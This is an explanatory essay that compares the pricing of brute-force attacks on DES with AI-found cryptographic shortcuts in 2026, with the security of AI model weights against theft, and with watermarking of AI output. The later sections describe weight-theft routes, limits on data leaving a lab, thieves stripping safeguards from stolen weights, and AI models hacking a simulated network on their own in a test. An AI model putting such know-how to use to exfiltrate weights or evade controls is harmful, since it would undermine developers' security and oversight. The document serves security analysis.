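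Rivest's forecast began with an estimate that a Java program could do 3,000 squarings per second in 1999, as he explained twenty years later in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He then used the semiconductor industry's roadmaps and assumed that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012, and 7.5% faster each year after that. Even at the higher rate, speed would double only every three and a half years. That is slower than the 18 months for DES because cheaper chips don't help with a calculation that only one chip can do at a time. On these assumptions, the solver would do more than nine-tenths of the work after 2012.

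Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. He used a consumer Intel processor and a free library for large-number arithmetic, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that his calculation took three years and three months. A team called Cryptophage finished less than four weeks later. It used an FPGA and a new squaring algorithm, and needed only two months.

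Rivest said that the estimate had been "within a factor of two", since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. The forecast was much less accurate about computing speed. Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings per second, while Rivest's growth rates imply about 53,000 for a computer of 2016, when Fabrot started. Cryptophage averaged about 15 million per second, some 230 times the speed that Rivest's rates imply for 2019. The puzzle lasted 20 years largely because hardly anyone worked on it, and Rivest did not know that Fabrot was working on it.

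Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the resources needed for a single squaring had fallen much more than predicted, although the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings remained unbroken. None of this involved a shortcut in the usual sense, so a forecast can fail badly even if it gets the number of steps exactly right.

This forecast failed in the unsafe direction, probably because Rivest started from a Java program on an ordinary computer. Better software and specialised hardware then brought large one-off gains on top of the yearly trend. The FBI and the National Security Agency had made a similar mistake in 1997, when they judged DES by the speed of general-purpose computers. The people who estimated the price of breaking DES instead started from the best purpose-built machine they could design, so little was left to gain except from better chips.

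Rivest has since set a replacement puzzle. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* predicts that it will last at least 15 years, until 2034. It requires 2^56 squarings, which is also the number of DES keys. Cryptophage would have needed about 150 years to do them at its 2019 speed, so this time the forecast allows for a tenfold increase in average speed.

### Cheaper computing or more of it

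A search can also speed up because people use more computers, so a faster search doesn't necessarily mean that each trial became cheaper. RSA Data Security's contests to break another cipher, RC5, illustrate this. They used several key lengths, and volunteers attempted most of them. According to Clayton's survey, a 48-bit key took 13 days to find in 1997 and a 56-bit key took about 270 days. Volunteers found a 64-bit key in 2002, after testing 85% of the possible keys.

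The volunteers had thus advanced by 16 bits in less than six years, while costs halving every 18 months would account for about four. They gained the rest by searching longer and using more machines. Their top speed for the 56-bit key was 7 billion keys per second, and by October 2001 they were testing 157 billion per second. If costs halved every 18 months, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about six in that 22-fold increase.

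Later, the volunteers' search speed fell far behind the forecast. *Verifiable brute force strength*, an online collection of search speeds, lists their search for a 72-bit RC5 key at 2^39.7 keys per second in February 2025, or about 900 billion. That is less than six times the speed of October 2001, although 18-month halvings would have made computing almost 50,000 times cheaper in between. The obvious explanation is that most volunteers had lost interest. At the 2025 speed, searching all the 72-bit keys would take about 166 years.

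Lenstra and Verheul avoided this confusion by giving budgets and prices separate terms in their formula. The same separation matters for AI. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown largely because developers spend more on each run, so its growth doesn't measure how fast a fixed computation gets cheaper. AI chip prices are a closer measure, but only for the calculations those chips do well, which don't include testing keys.

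Bitcoin mining is the largest public example of profitable search on purpose-built hardware. Miners use chips that only compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The first miner to find a hash below a set limit receives new bitcoins. *Verifiable brute force strength* puts miners' combined speed in February 2025 at 2^69.4 hashes per second, roughly 900 million times that of the RC5 volunteers.

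If each hash were a trial of a DES key, the miners would try every key in about a ten-thousandth of a second. They would need about 18 days to try every 90-bit key, the length that Blaze and colleagues recommended in 1996 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. Blaze and colleagues assumed an attacker with at most $300 million, and their recommendation only ran to 2016, so this doesn't refute it. Mining chips also can't test cipher keys, so an attacker would have to build an equivalent network from scratch.

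The cost of such a network gives a rough check on Lenstra's formula, which requires about 85 bits for 2025. If the equipment costs $10 for every trillion hashes per second (an assumed round figure), the whole network costs about $8 billion. It would find an 85-bit key in seven hours on average, which works out to about 2.2 billion dollar-days. That is about 55 times Lenstra's standard, so the formula requires about six bits more than needed to meet that standard, much as it did in 2006.

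The exact price makes no practical difference for 128-bit keys, because trying them all at the miners' speed of February 2025 would take about 14 billion years.

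## What happens when a better method, and not more hardware, shrinks the margin?

Those 14 billion years assume that an attacker has to try the keys one by one. A better method can make most of the trials unnecessary, so cryptographers distinguish a key's length from its security level, the base-2 logarithm of the work the best known attack needs. For DES, both are about 56. Triple DES with three different keys has 168 key bits, but a decades-old shortcut lowers its security level to 112.

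A better method can remove many bits of the margin at once and without warning, whereas cheaper hardware removes one bit every 18 to 30 months, and anyone can follow the prices.

### Why hardware set the price of DES

Cryptographers found shortcuts against DES. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of similar messages. They later showed that it could find a DES key from about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which uses slight statistical links between messages, ciphertexts and key bits. It needs about 2^43 known messages and a similar amount of work. An average brute-force search takes 2^55 trials, so Matsui's method reduced the work by about 12 bits. At Lenstra's rate of 18 months per bit, hardware improvements would have taken 18 years to achieve the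 same reduction.

Matsui carried out the attack in 1994, three years before the DESCHALL volunteers won the first contest. His 12 workstations recovered a DES key in 50 days, but they spent about 40 of those days encrypting messages with the key they were meant to find. A real attacker would have to get 2^43 eight-byte blocks, about 70 terabytes, all encrypted with the same key, from the key's owner. Sending that much data over a 10-megabit connection would have taken almost two years, while brute force needs only a block or two.

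So the shortcuts hardly affected the cost of a practical attack, and apart from precomputed tables, the price of breaking DES depended on hardware. The price curve was smooth partly because the designers of DES had found and blocked the most dangerous shortcut, differential cryptanalysis, about 16 years before the public heard of it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM engineers behind DES, disclosed in 1994 that the team had known about the method since 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. IBM kept the method secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA).

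There is no equivalent of Moore's law for better methods of attack, but Lenstra tried to forecast them for RSA, a cipher that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. Better factoring methods had so far contributed about as much as better hardware, so he assumed that the cost of an attack would halve every nine months instead of every 18. That rate fit the previous few decades of factoring research reasonably well.

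### HAWK and AES in July 2026

HAWK is a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a particular key. NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack cuts the expected number of operations needed to find a key for HAWK-256, the small version, from 2^64 to 2^38.

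Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The person running the model had studied theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography.

A reduction of 26 bits cuts the attack's work by a factor of 67 million. Faster hardware would have taken 39 years to achieve that at 18 months per bit, or 65 years at 30 months per bit, which fits the DES record better. An operation against HAWK isn't the same as a trial of a DES key, so the remaining 38 bits can't be treated like a 38-bit DES key. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Without the reduction, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years.

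Nobody had to change any software, because no one uses HAWK yet and its designers offered HAWK-256 only as a practice target. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but the damage to them is serious because the attack roughly halves their security level, whereas faster hardware removes the same number of bits from every key. Halving 128 bits of security removes 64 bits, which would take 96 years of hardware progress at Lenstra's rate. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would then lose much of its efficiency, which was the main reason to choose it.

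The $100,000 paid for a shortcut, and was less than half of what EFF's Deep Crack project cost. Once someone has published a shortcut, the next attacker pays only for the computing. Deep Crack, by contrast, needed several days for every key, and a second machine would have cost nearly as much as the first.

Dividing $100,000 by 26 also doesn't show that AI can remove a bit of security for under $4,000, because the $100,000 excludes the researchers' time and Anthropic chose to describe its strongest results. Its other results varied enormously, as the table shows. Most of these targets are ciphers that scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how large the full cipher's security margin is.

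| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, with as many messages |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 message pairs and 2^86 work | Under 2^30 messages, and a few hours at most on a desktop PC |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions | Practical |
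| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | Various | Less than 10 times better |

The AES result attracted attention because AES now protects most encrypted data. On the DES scale, a speed-up of 200 to 800 times equals 8 to 10 bits, or 11 to 14 years. It is of no practical use to an attacker, because the improved attack still takes about 2^89 operations and the key's owner must first encrypt 2^105 messages that the attacker has chosen. Even if the owner could encrypt as fast as all the world's Bitcoin miners compute hashes, that would take more than 1,600 years. The need for too much data from the key's owner also kept Matsui's attack on DES out of practical use, though that attack needed far less. The AES attack also covers three fewer rounds than the real cipher, so it does not break full AES.

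The attack on HAWK is the more important of the two results, and it was much easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it finds the key. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

### Results about enormous inputs

Two later results sounded more alarming than the HAWK attack but have had less effect on actual keys. Both concern how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

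In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had used since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n yes-or-no variables meets a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so better methods could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, explains that the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n.

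Anyone can rewrite the search for a key as a puzzle of this kind, but the puzzle needs variables for the cipher's intermediate steps as well as for the key bits, so a 56-bit or 128-bit search turns into one with far more variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search, with no saving, on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

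The refutation therefore gives no reason to lengthen any key. Cryptographers choose key lengths based on the best attacks they know, and none of those got faster. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer establish their conclusions, which may still be true.

The other result concerns post-quantum cryptography, the encryption and signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Much of today's internet security depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve with a method Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the schemes more efficient.

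On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, one of which describes a new quantum attack on some structured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier and published its assessment the same day as the papers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than known attacks need. By Lenstra's formula, a security level of 1,000 bits would be adequate until 3398.

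The attack matters because the computation it needs grows slowly with n, the size of each structured component. It grows as n to a power proportional to log n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the logarithm of the computation by about a quarter, whereas with an exponential attack the logarithm would double. Larger components would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The present standards don't depend on that gain, because they keep n at 256 and reach higher security by using more components. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these are only slightly better than exponential.

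The panel expects researchers to improve the quantum attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever make it more efficient at practical sizes. A work factor of 2^1000 doesn't guarantee security, since it describes only the first version of the attack. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) nevertheless advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

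The review group favours continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support. It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

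The three other papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic also said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. The panel counts this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured systems. A failed search by a capable model is some evidence of security, but how much depends on how hard the model tried.

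### The warnings of December 2026

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA published a separate joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three US government bodies said that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but did not name any algorithm. In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

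The next day NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with the most critical systems, and called for new projections of how long existing encryption will last. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. He also points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer to the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures.

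On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were the discoveries the government had meant. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery.

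EFF, which had raised the alarm over DES, responded calmly this time. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world" and told users to keep their software up to date.

The public still can't place these discoveries on the DES scale, because neither the government nor the companies have said how many bits any system lost. A weakness could cut the work an attack requires by a factor of a thousand and still leave the attack impractical for everyone. "No immediate threat" is consistent with either a large loss from a large margin or a small loss from a small one, and the two would call for different levels of urgency.

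The companies' change of plans is a better clue to how seriously they take the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. No change in hardware prices could have moved their plans by several years so quickly. The US government's existing deadlines are much later. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an executive order of June 2026 gave agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to do the same for signatures, and until 2035 to finish.

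Diffie's old worry about tapes and disks applies here too, since the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

### A smooth decline with jumps

Lenstra's forecast can accommodate shortcuts if it has a second term:

security level after t years = starting level − t/h − bits lost to shortcuts

Here h is the time that hardware takes to remove one bit. At 18 months per bit, hardware removes about 13 bits in 20 years, and a designer can add 13 bits at the start to compensate. The shortcut term is zero in most years for most systems, but when someone finds a shortcut, it may be 26 bits or the whole margin. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, lost its whole margin in 2022, when researchers working without AI found a way to break it in an hour on a laptop.

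Extra bits are a good defence against a shortcut that saves a fixed factor, but many more are needed against one that halves the security level. They are practically useless against an attack like the one on SIKE. This is why the review group wants more standards based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a shortcut that ruins a given system. The system then has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. If the annual chance is 5%, it has only a 36% chance of lasting that long, although hardware has removed the same 13 bits in both cases. A hybrid of two such systems fails only if both do. At the 1% rate, a hybrid has about a 3% chance of failing within 20 years, compared with 18% for one system alone. At the 5% rate, it has a 41% chance, compared with 64%. These figures assume that the two systems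 fail independently, which is optimistic if the same AI models are searching for weaknesses in both.

Nobody knows the real rate, but there are reasons to think it is rising. Anthropic wrote in July that language models had gone within one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Less than five months later, two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that some of the algorithms AI finds "will break currently deployed cryptosystems" (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

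The burst of discoveries may not continue, though. If the weaknesses were always there, AI may be working through a backlog that human experts were too few to clear, and the systems that survive will deserve more trust than before. The AES result fits this view. Claude produced about a billion tokens of output while working on AES, one of the most studied ciphers, without weakening the full cipher. Systems that are newer, less studied or dependent on a neat mathematical structure are at greater risk.

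The published record can't settle the question because it consists mostly of successes. To estimate the rate of shortcuts, a forecaster would need to know how many systems the models attacked without result, and how much effort went into those attacks. CIRG has asked the AI companies for this information. The record is also missing some successes, because the companies are withholding their most important findings, much as IBM once did with differential cryptanalysis. For now, a forecaster can estimate the hardware term from decades of prices, but has to guess the rate of shortcuts and should plan for a range that includes a much higher rate than in the past.

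## How much of the protection of AI model weights depends on computing cost?

Very little of the protection of AI model weights depends on computing cost. An AI developer can encrypt the file that holds the weights so well that nobody will ever find the key by searching. But the developer must also store the key somewhere and decrypt the weights whenever the model runs. A thief who gets the key or the decrypted weights doesn't need to break the encryption. The safety of the file therefore depends mostly on people, networks and buildings, whose security can't be measured by key length.

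### The life of a weight file

Developers can encrypt the stored weights of a frontier model with AES. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommends holding the keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases a key only to approved users and programs. An intruder who takes over an approved program gets the decrypted weights whether the key has 128 bits or 256, so access rules matter more than the cipher. RAND also recommends that developers keep few copies of the weights and let staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult.

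Developers also have to send the file between data centres, for example from the one where the model was trained to others that run it. The two ends usually agree on a fresh AES key by public-key cryptography, which doesn't require them to have shared a secret before. A quantum computer or a mathematical shortcut could break that agreement without breaking AES. Someone who copies the traffic today can therefore keep the whole encrypted file until such an attack becomes possible. The wait may be shorter than expected, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026.

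*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. This protects against a fault in one supplier's product, but it doesn't help much if both devices use the same public-key method and someone breaks that method. For the largest transfers out of the most protected areas, the draft requires encrypted physical media instead of a network.

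Next, the AI chips load the weights, a step that protected hardware (also called confidential computing) can help secure. The manufacturer builds an identity key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove what it is and what code it is running. The key service can then release the decryption key to that chip alone. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts data before sending it to the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues write that the chips on sale still fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the ordinary processor next to them, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical tampering.

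The weights must be readable inside the chip while the model runs, but the developer can still limit how fast data leaves the building. If a hardware device caps all outgoing data at one megabit per second, one terabyte takes about three months to get out, even if nobody notices the theft. A faster computer doesn't help the thief, so the developer can rely on this protection without forecasting hardware prices.

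But a limit on outgoing data is much less favourable to the defender than a longer key. Each extra key bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, while doubling the time a theft takes halves the rate at which legitimate users can receive data. One megabit per second is enough for about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of text per second, at four bytes each, which might suit a research group. A public service that sends out a million tokens per second needs 32 times as much, and a terabyte could then leave in three days. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

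### Brute force against AES

The strongest attacker that Thiergart and colleagues consider is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Suppose it spent the entire budget on key-testing chips as cheap and fast as Bitcoin mining chips, at the assumed $10 for every trillion trials per second, and ran them for three years. It could expect to find a 94-bit key. An AES-128 key is 34 bits longer, so finding one would take about 17 billion times as much work.

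If costs halve every 18 months, the same budget will be enough to break a 128-bit key by around 2077, 51 years from now. Lenstra's formula gives 2090 because it assumes an attacker with a much smaller budget, and 2282 for AES-256. The longer key is mainly insurance, since it would keep about 128 bits of security even after a shortcut as severe as the one against HAWK.

So a weight thief has no reason to search for the key. A thief needs only one way to the file, and the cost of stealing it is roughly

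cost of theft = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where each c is the cost of one complete route. Brute force against AES is by far the largest of these numbers. Making it a thousand times cheaper leaves the minimum where it was, and so does adding more bits to the key.

### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Only password guessing is a search of the kind that broke DES, and people choose passwords so badly that a password's length is a poor guide to the work needed to guess it. Flaws in encryption or authentication, also on the list, are equivalent to shortcuts around such a search. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 routes in the real world.

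To judge which attackers could use which routes, RAND interviewed 32 experts and roughly averaged their opinions into feasibility scores from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only basic defences, and they are not measured frequencies. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about spies, physical intrusion and states.

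RAND then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop one class of attacker. Every level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system |
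| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

The scheme also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number of layers is its nearest equivalent to a key length. If every layer stopped nine attacks in ten and the layers failed independently, one attack in 100 would get through two layers, one in 10,000 through four and one in 100 million through eight. Each layer would then add the equivalent of a little over three bits to a key. In practice layers share administrators, suppliers and buildings, so one bribed employee may defeat several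 at once. RAND warns that a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights can make all the other protection irrelevant, and layers also slow down the developer's own staff.

Some of the experts did not accept the top of the scale, either because they thought SL3 was already sufficient against everyone or because they thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

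### The levels that developers have reached

No public audit places each company on the scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker made an informed guess that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. The speaker added that none of this was publicly stated.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers publicly promise to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others make no public promise. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the best of their time, from Meta and Mistral, but a leak by someone with access isn't a break-in. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because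 national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

OpenAI tightened its protection in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the measures include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. These measures are consistent with several of RAND's security levels, since encryption appears from SL1 upwards.

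Work on SL5 is still at the planning stage. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and they don't know whether any long-distance connection can withstand a determined state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues for dedicated hardware to guard weights where existing protected hardware isn't good enough, for instance in sensitive national security work.

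*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends the five levels from weights to the methods that make models better. A method may be short enough to explain in a conversation, so capping outgoing data does not protect it. The researchers' main proposed defence is to divide the knowledge among staff so that few people know all of it. They too think the top two levels might require government support.

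### A network break-in for $168

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that the two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours.

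Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version of the model would run into the safeguards, but someone who had stolen the weights might not, since *AI Security Priorities* points out that a thief could strip them from the model. Because of the other two conditions, $168 is too low an estimate of the cost of breaking into a defended network, and nobody has published how much too low it is.

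The result is still remarkable compared with April, when the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI. But some targets are harder than Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, covers tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any at the highest difficulty.

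The test also covers only part of RAND's list. Fifteen of the 38 routes belong to the four groups that RAND treats as ordinary digital security, and we can learn little from a simulated network about bribery, tampered chips or a break-in at the data centre. The target was also not an AI laboratory with isolated weight storage.

### Can anyone track such a price?

The two medians look like the start of a series similar to the one for DES. The price fell by a factor of 2.6 between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. That would be a halving time of about two months, a ninth of the 18 months that Lenstra assumed.

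There are two good reasons not to extend that line. First, dividing each median cost by the median time gives about $10 per hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The hourly cost hardly changed, so the saving came from the newer model needing less time, which resembles a better method more than cheaper hardware. Second, the progress came in a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks never worked, so it has no cost to plot, and nobody could have extrapolated from its results to $429. A DES search, by contrast, always had a cost that could be estimated, even when no one could afford it.

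The $168 covers only the use of the model, not its training, much as Mandiant's $600 for a DES key left out the cost of making the tables. The owner of a real network can also repair the weakness after the first break-in, or use the same model to look for it beforehand, whereas DES never changed. AISI could keep Zero Energy unchanged too and publish the median cost for every new model, which would produce a proper series, but for a network that nobody uses.

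A measure with a longer history is the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, the length almost triples in a year, and at the second it grows almost sixfold. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections. Because the estimated rate changed this much in three months, the trend is a poor basis for a plan that covers several years. It also measures models' ability rather than price.

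Attacks on protected hardware have prices as well. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published two physical attacks on the protected modes of server processors. They put the equipment cost at about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for TEE.fail. Neither figure includes the cost of getting to the machine, which is likely to be most of the expense if the machine is in a guarded data centre. These prices don't form a series either, because the attacks exploit particular designs, and the next generation of chips may remove the weakness or introduce another.

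Security specialists estimate what attacks cost, and RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for a previously unknown flaw in the Chrome browser. It warns against relying on such figures when the attacker is a state. A state that has already paid for its tools and staff can use them again, so one more attack costs it far less than the full price. Anyone could calculate the cost of Deep Crack's next key from the machine's price and speed, but an outsider can't calculate the cost of an intelligence agency's next attack.

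### How long the weights have to stay secret

In 1996, Blaze and colleagues planned for 20 years of secrecy. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, an attack becomes about 10,000 times cheaper over that period, so they needed to forecast computing costs.

Weights lose their value much sooner. In July 2026 AISI compared the hacking ability of models and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a thief gains much less from stealing the closed one.

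Better algorithms also reduce the value of old weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to train a model to a fixed performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls eightfold in two years. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a search for the encryption key becomes only about 2.5 times cheaper over the same two years, which one or two extra key bits would offset. If the cost halves every 30 months, the search becomes 1.7 times cheaper.

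This also makes copied traffic less alarming for weights than for diplomatic messages. Someone who records a transfer in 2026 and can decrypt it only in 2035 gets a nine-year-old model. A shortcut that worked within months would be more serious because the model would still be recent, and developers can't rule one out.

Four to seven months is probably too short a protection period to plan for, though. The figure covers only hacking ability, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also counts from the date of release, so a company that uses a model internally for six months before releasing it has to protect it for those months too. Thiergart and colleagues expect that more and more of a model's value will come from internal research. Old weights may also reveal some of the methods used to make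 them, which can remain useful after the model is out of date.

Even so, a protection that lasts a year or two can be enough if it only needs to slow a thief down. A thief who hid a terabyte in 1% of the traffic from the public service that sends out a million tokens per second would need more than nine months, and by then open-weight models might have caught up. The same delay would be useless for a secret that had to be kept for 20 years.

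A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. A bank that decided in 1998 that DES was too weak could change its cipher and protect the next day's messages, but a stolen copy of a model will still run after the developer changes every key and password in the company. Running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, by RAND's 2024 estimate. The theft would do the most damage in the first months, while no open-weight model is as capable, so even excellent protection next year would be of little use for a model that exists now.

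## Do watermarks on AI output weaken as computing gets cheaper?

Cheaper computing does little to weaken watermarks, because the changes used to remove them already cost very little. The developer gives people the marked text or image and only wants to be able to recognise it later, so anyone who wants to remove the mark can alter the text or image without finding a secret key. Better models are a bigger threat, because they rewrite text well and leave less room for a mark in the first place.

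### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to tilt that draw so that someone with the key can check for it afterwards:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
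2. The generator splits the vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens. The split looks random and changes with the previous token, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The software adds a little to the scores of the marked tokens before the model draws.
4. A detector later recreates the split at each position in a text and counts the marked tokens. It needs the key, but not the model.

The small addition often determines which word is chosen when several would do equally well, but it changes almost nothing when one word is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

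Text that someone wrote without the key also contains marked tokens, but only about as many as chance predicts. The detector therefore calculates

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

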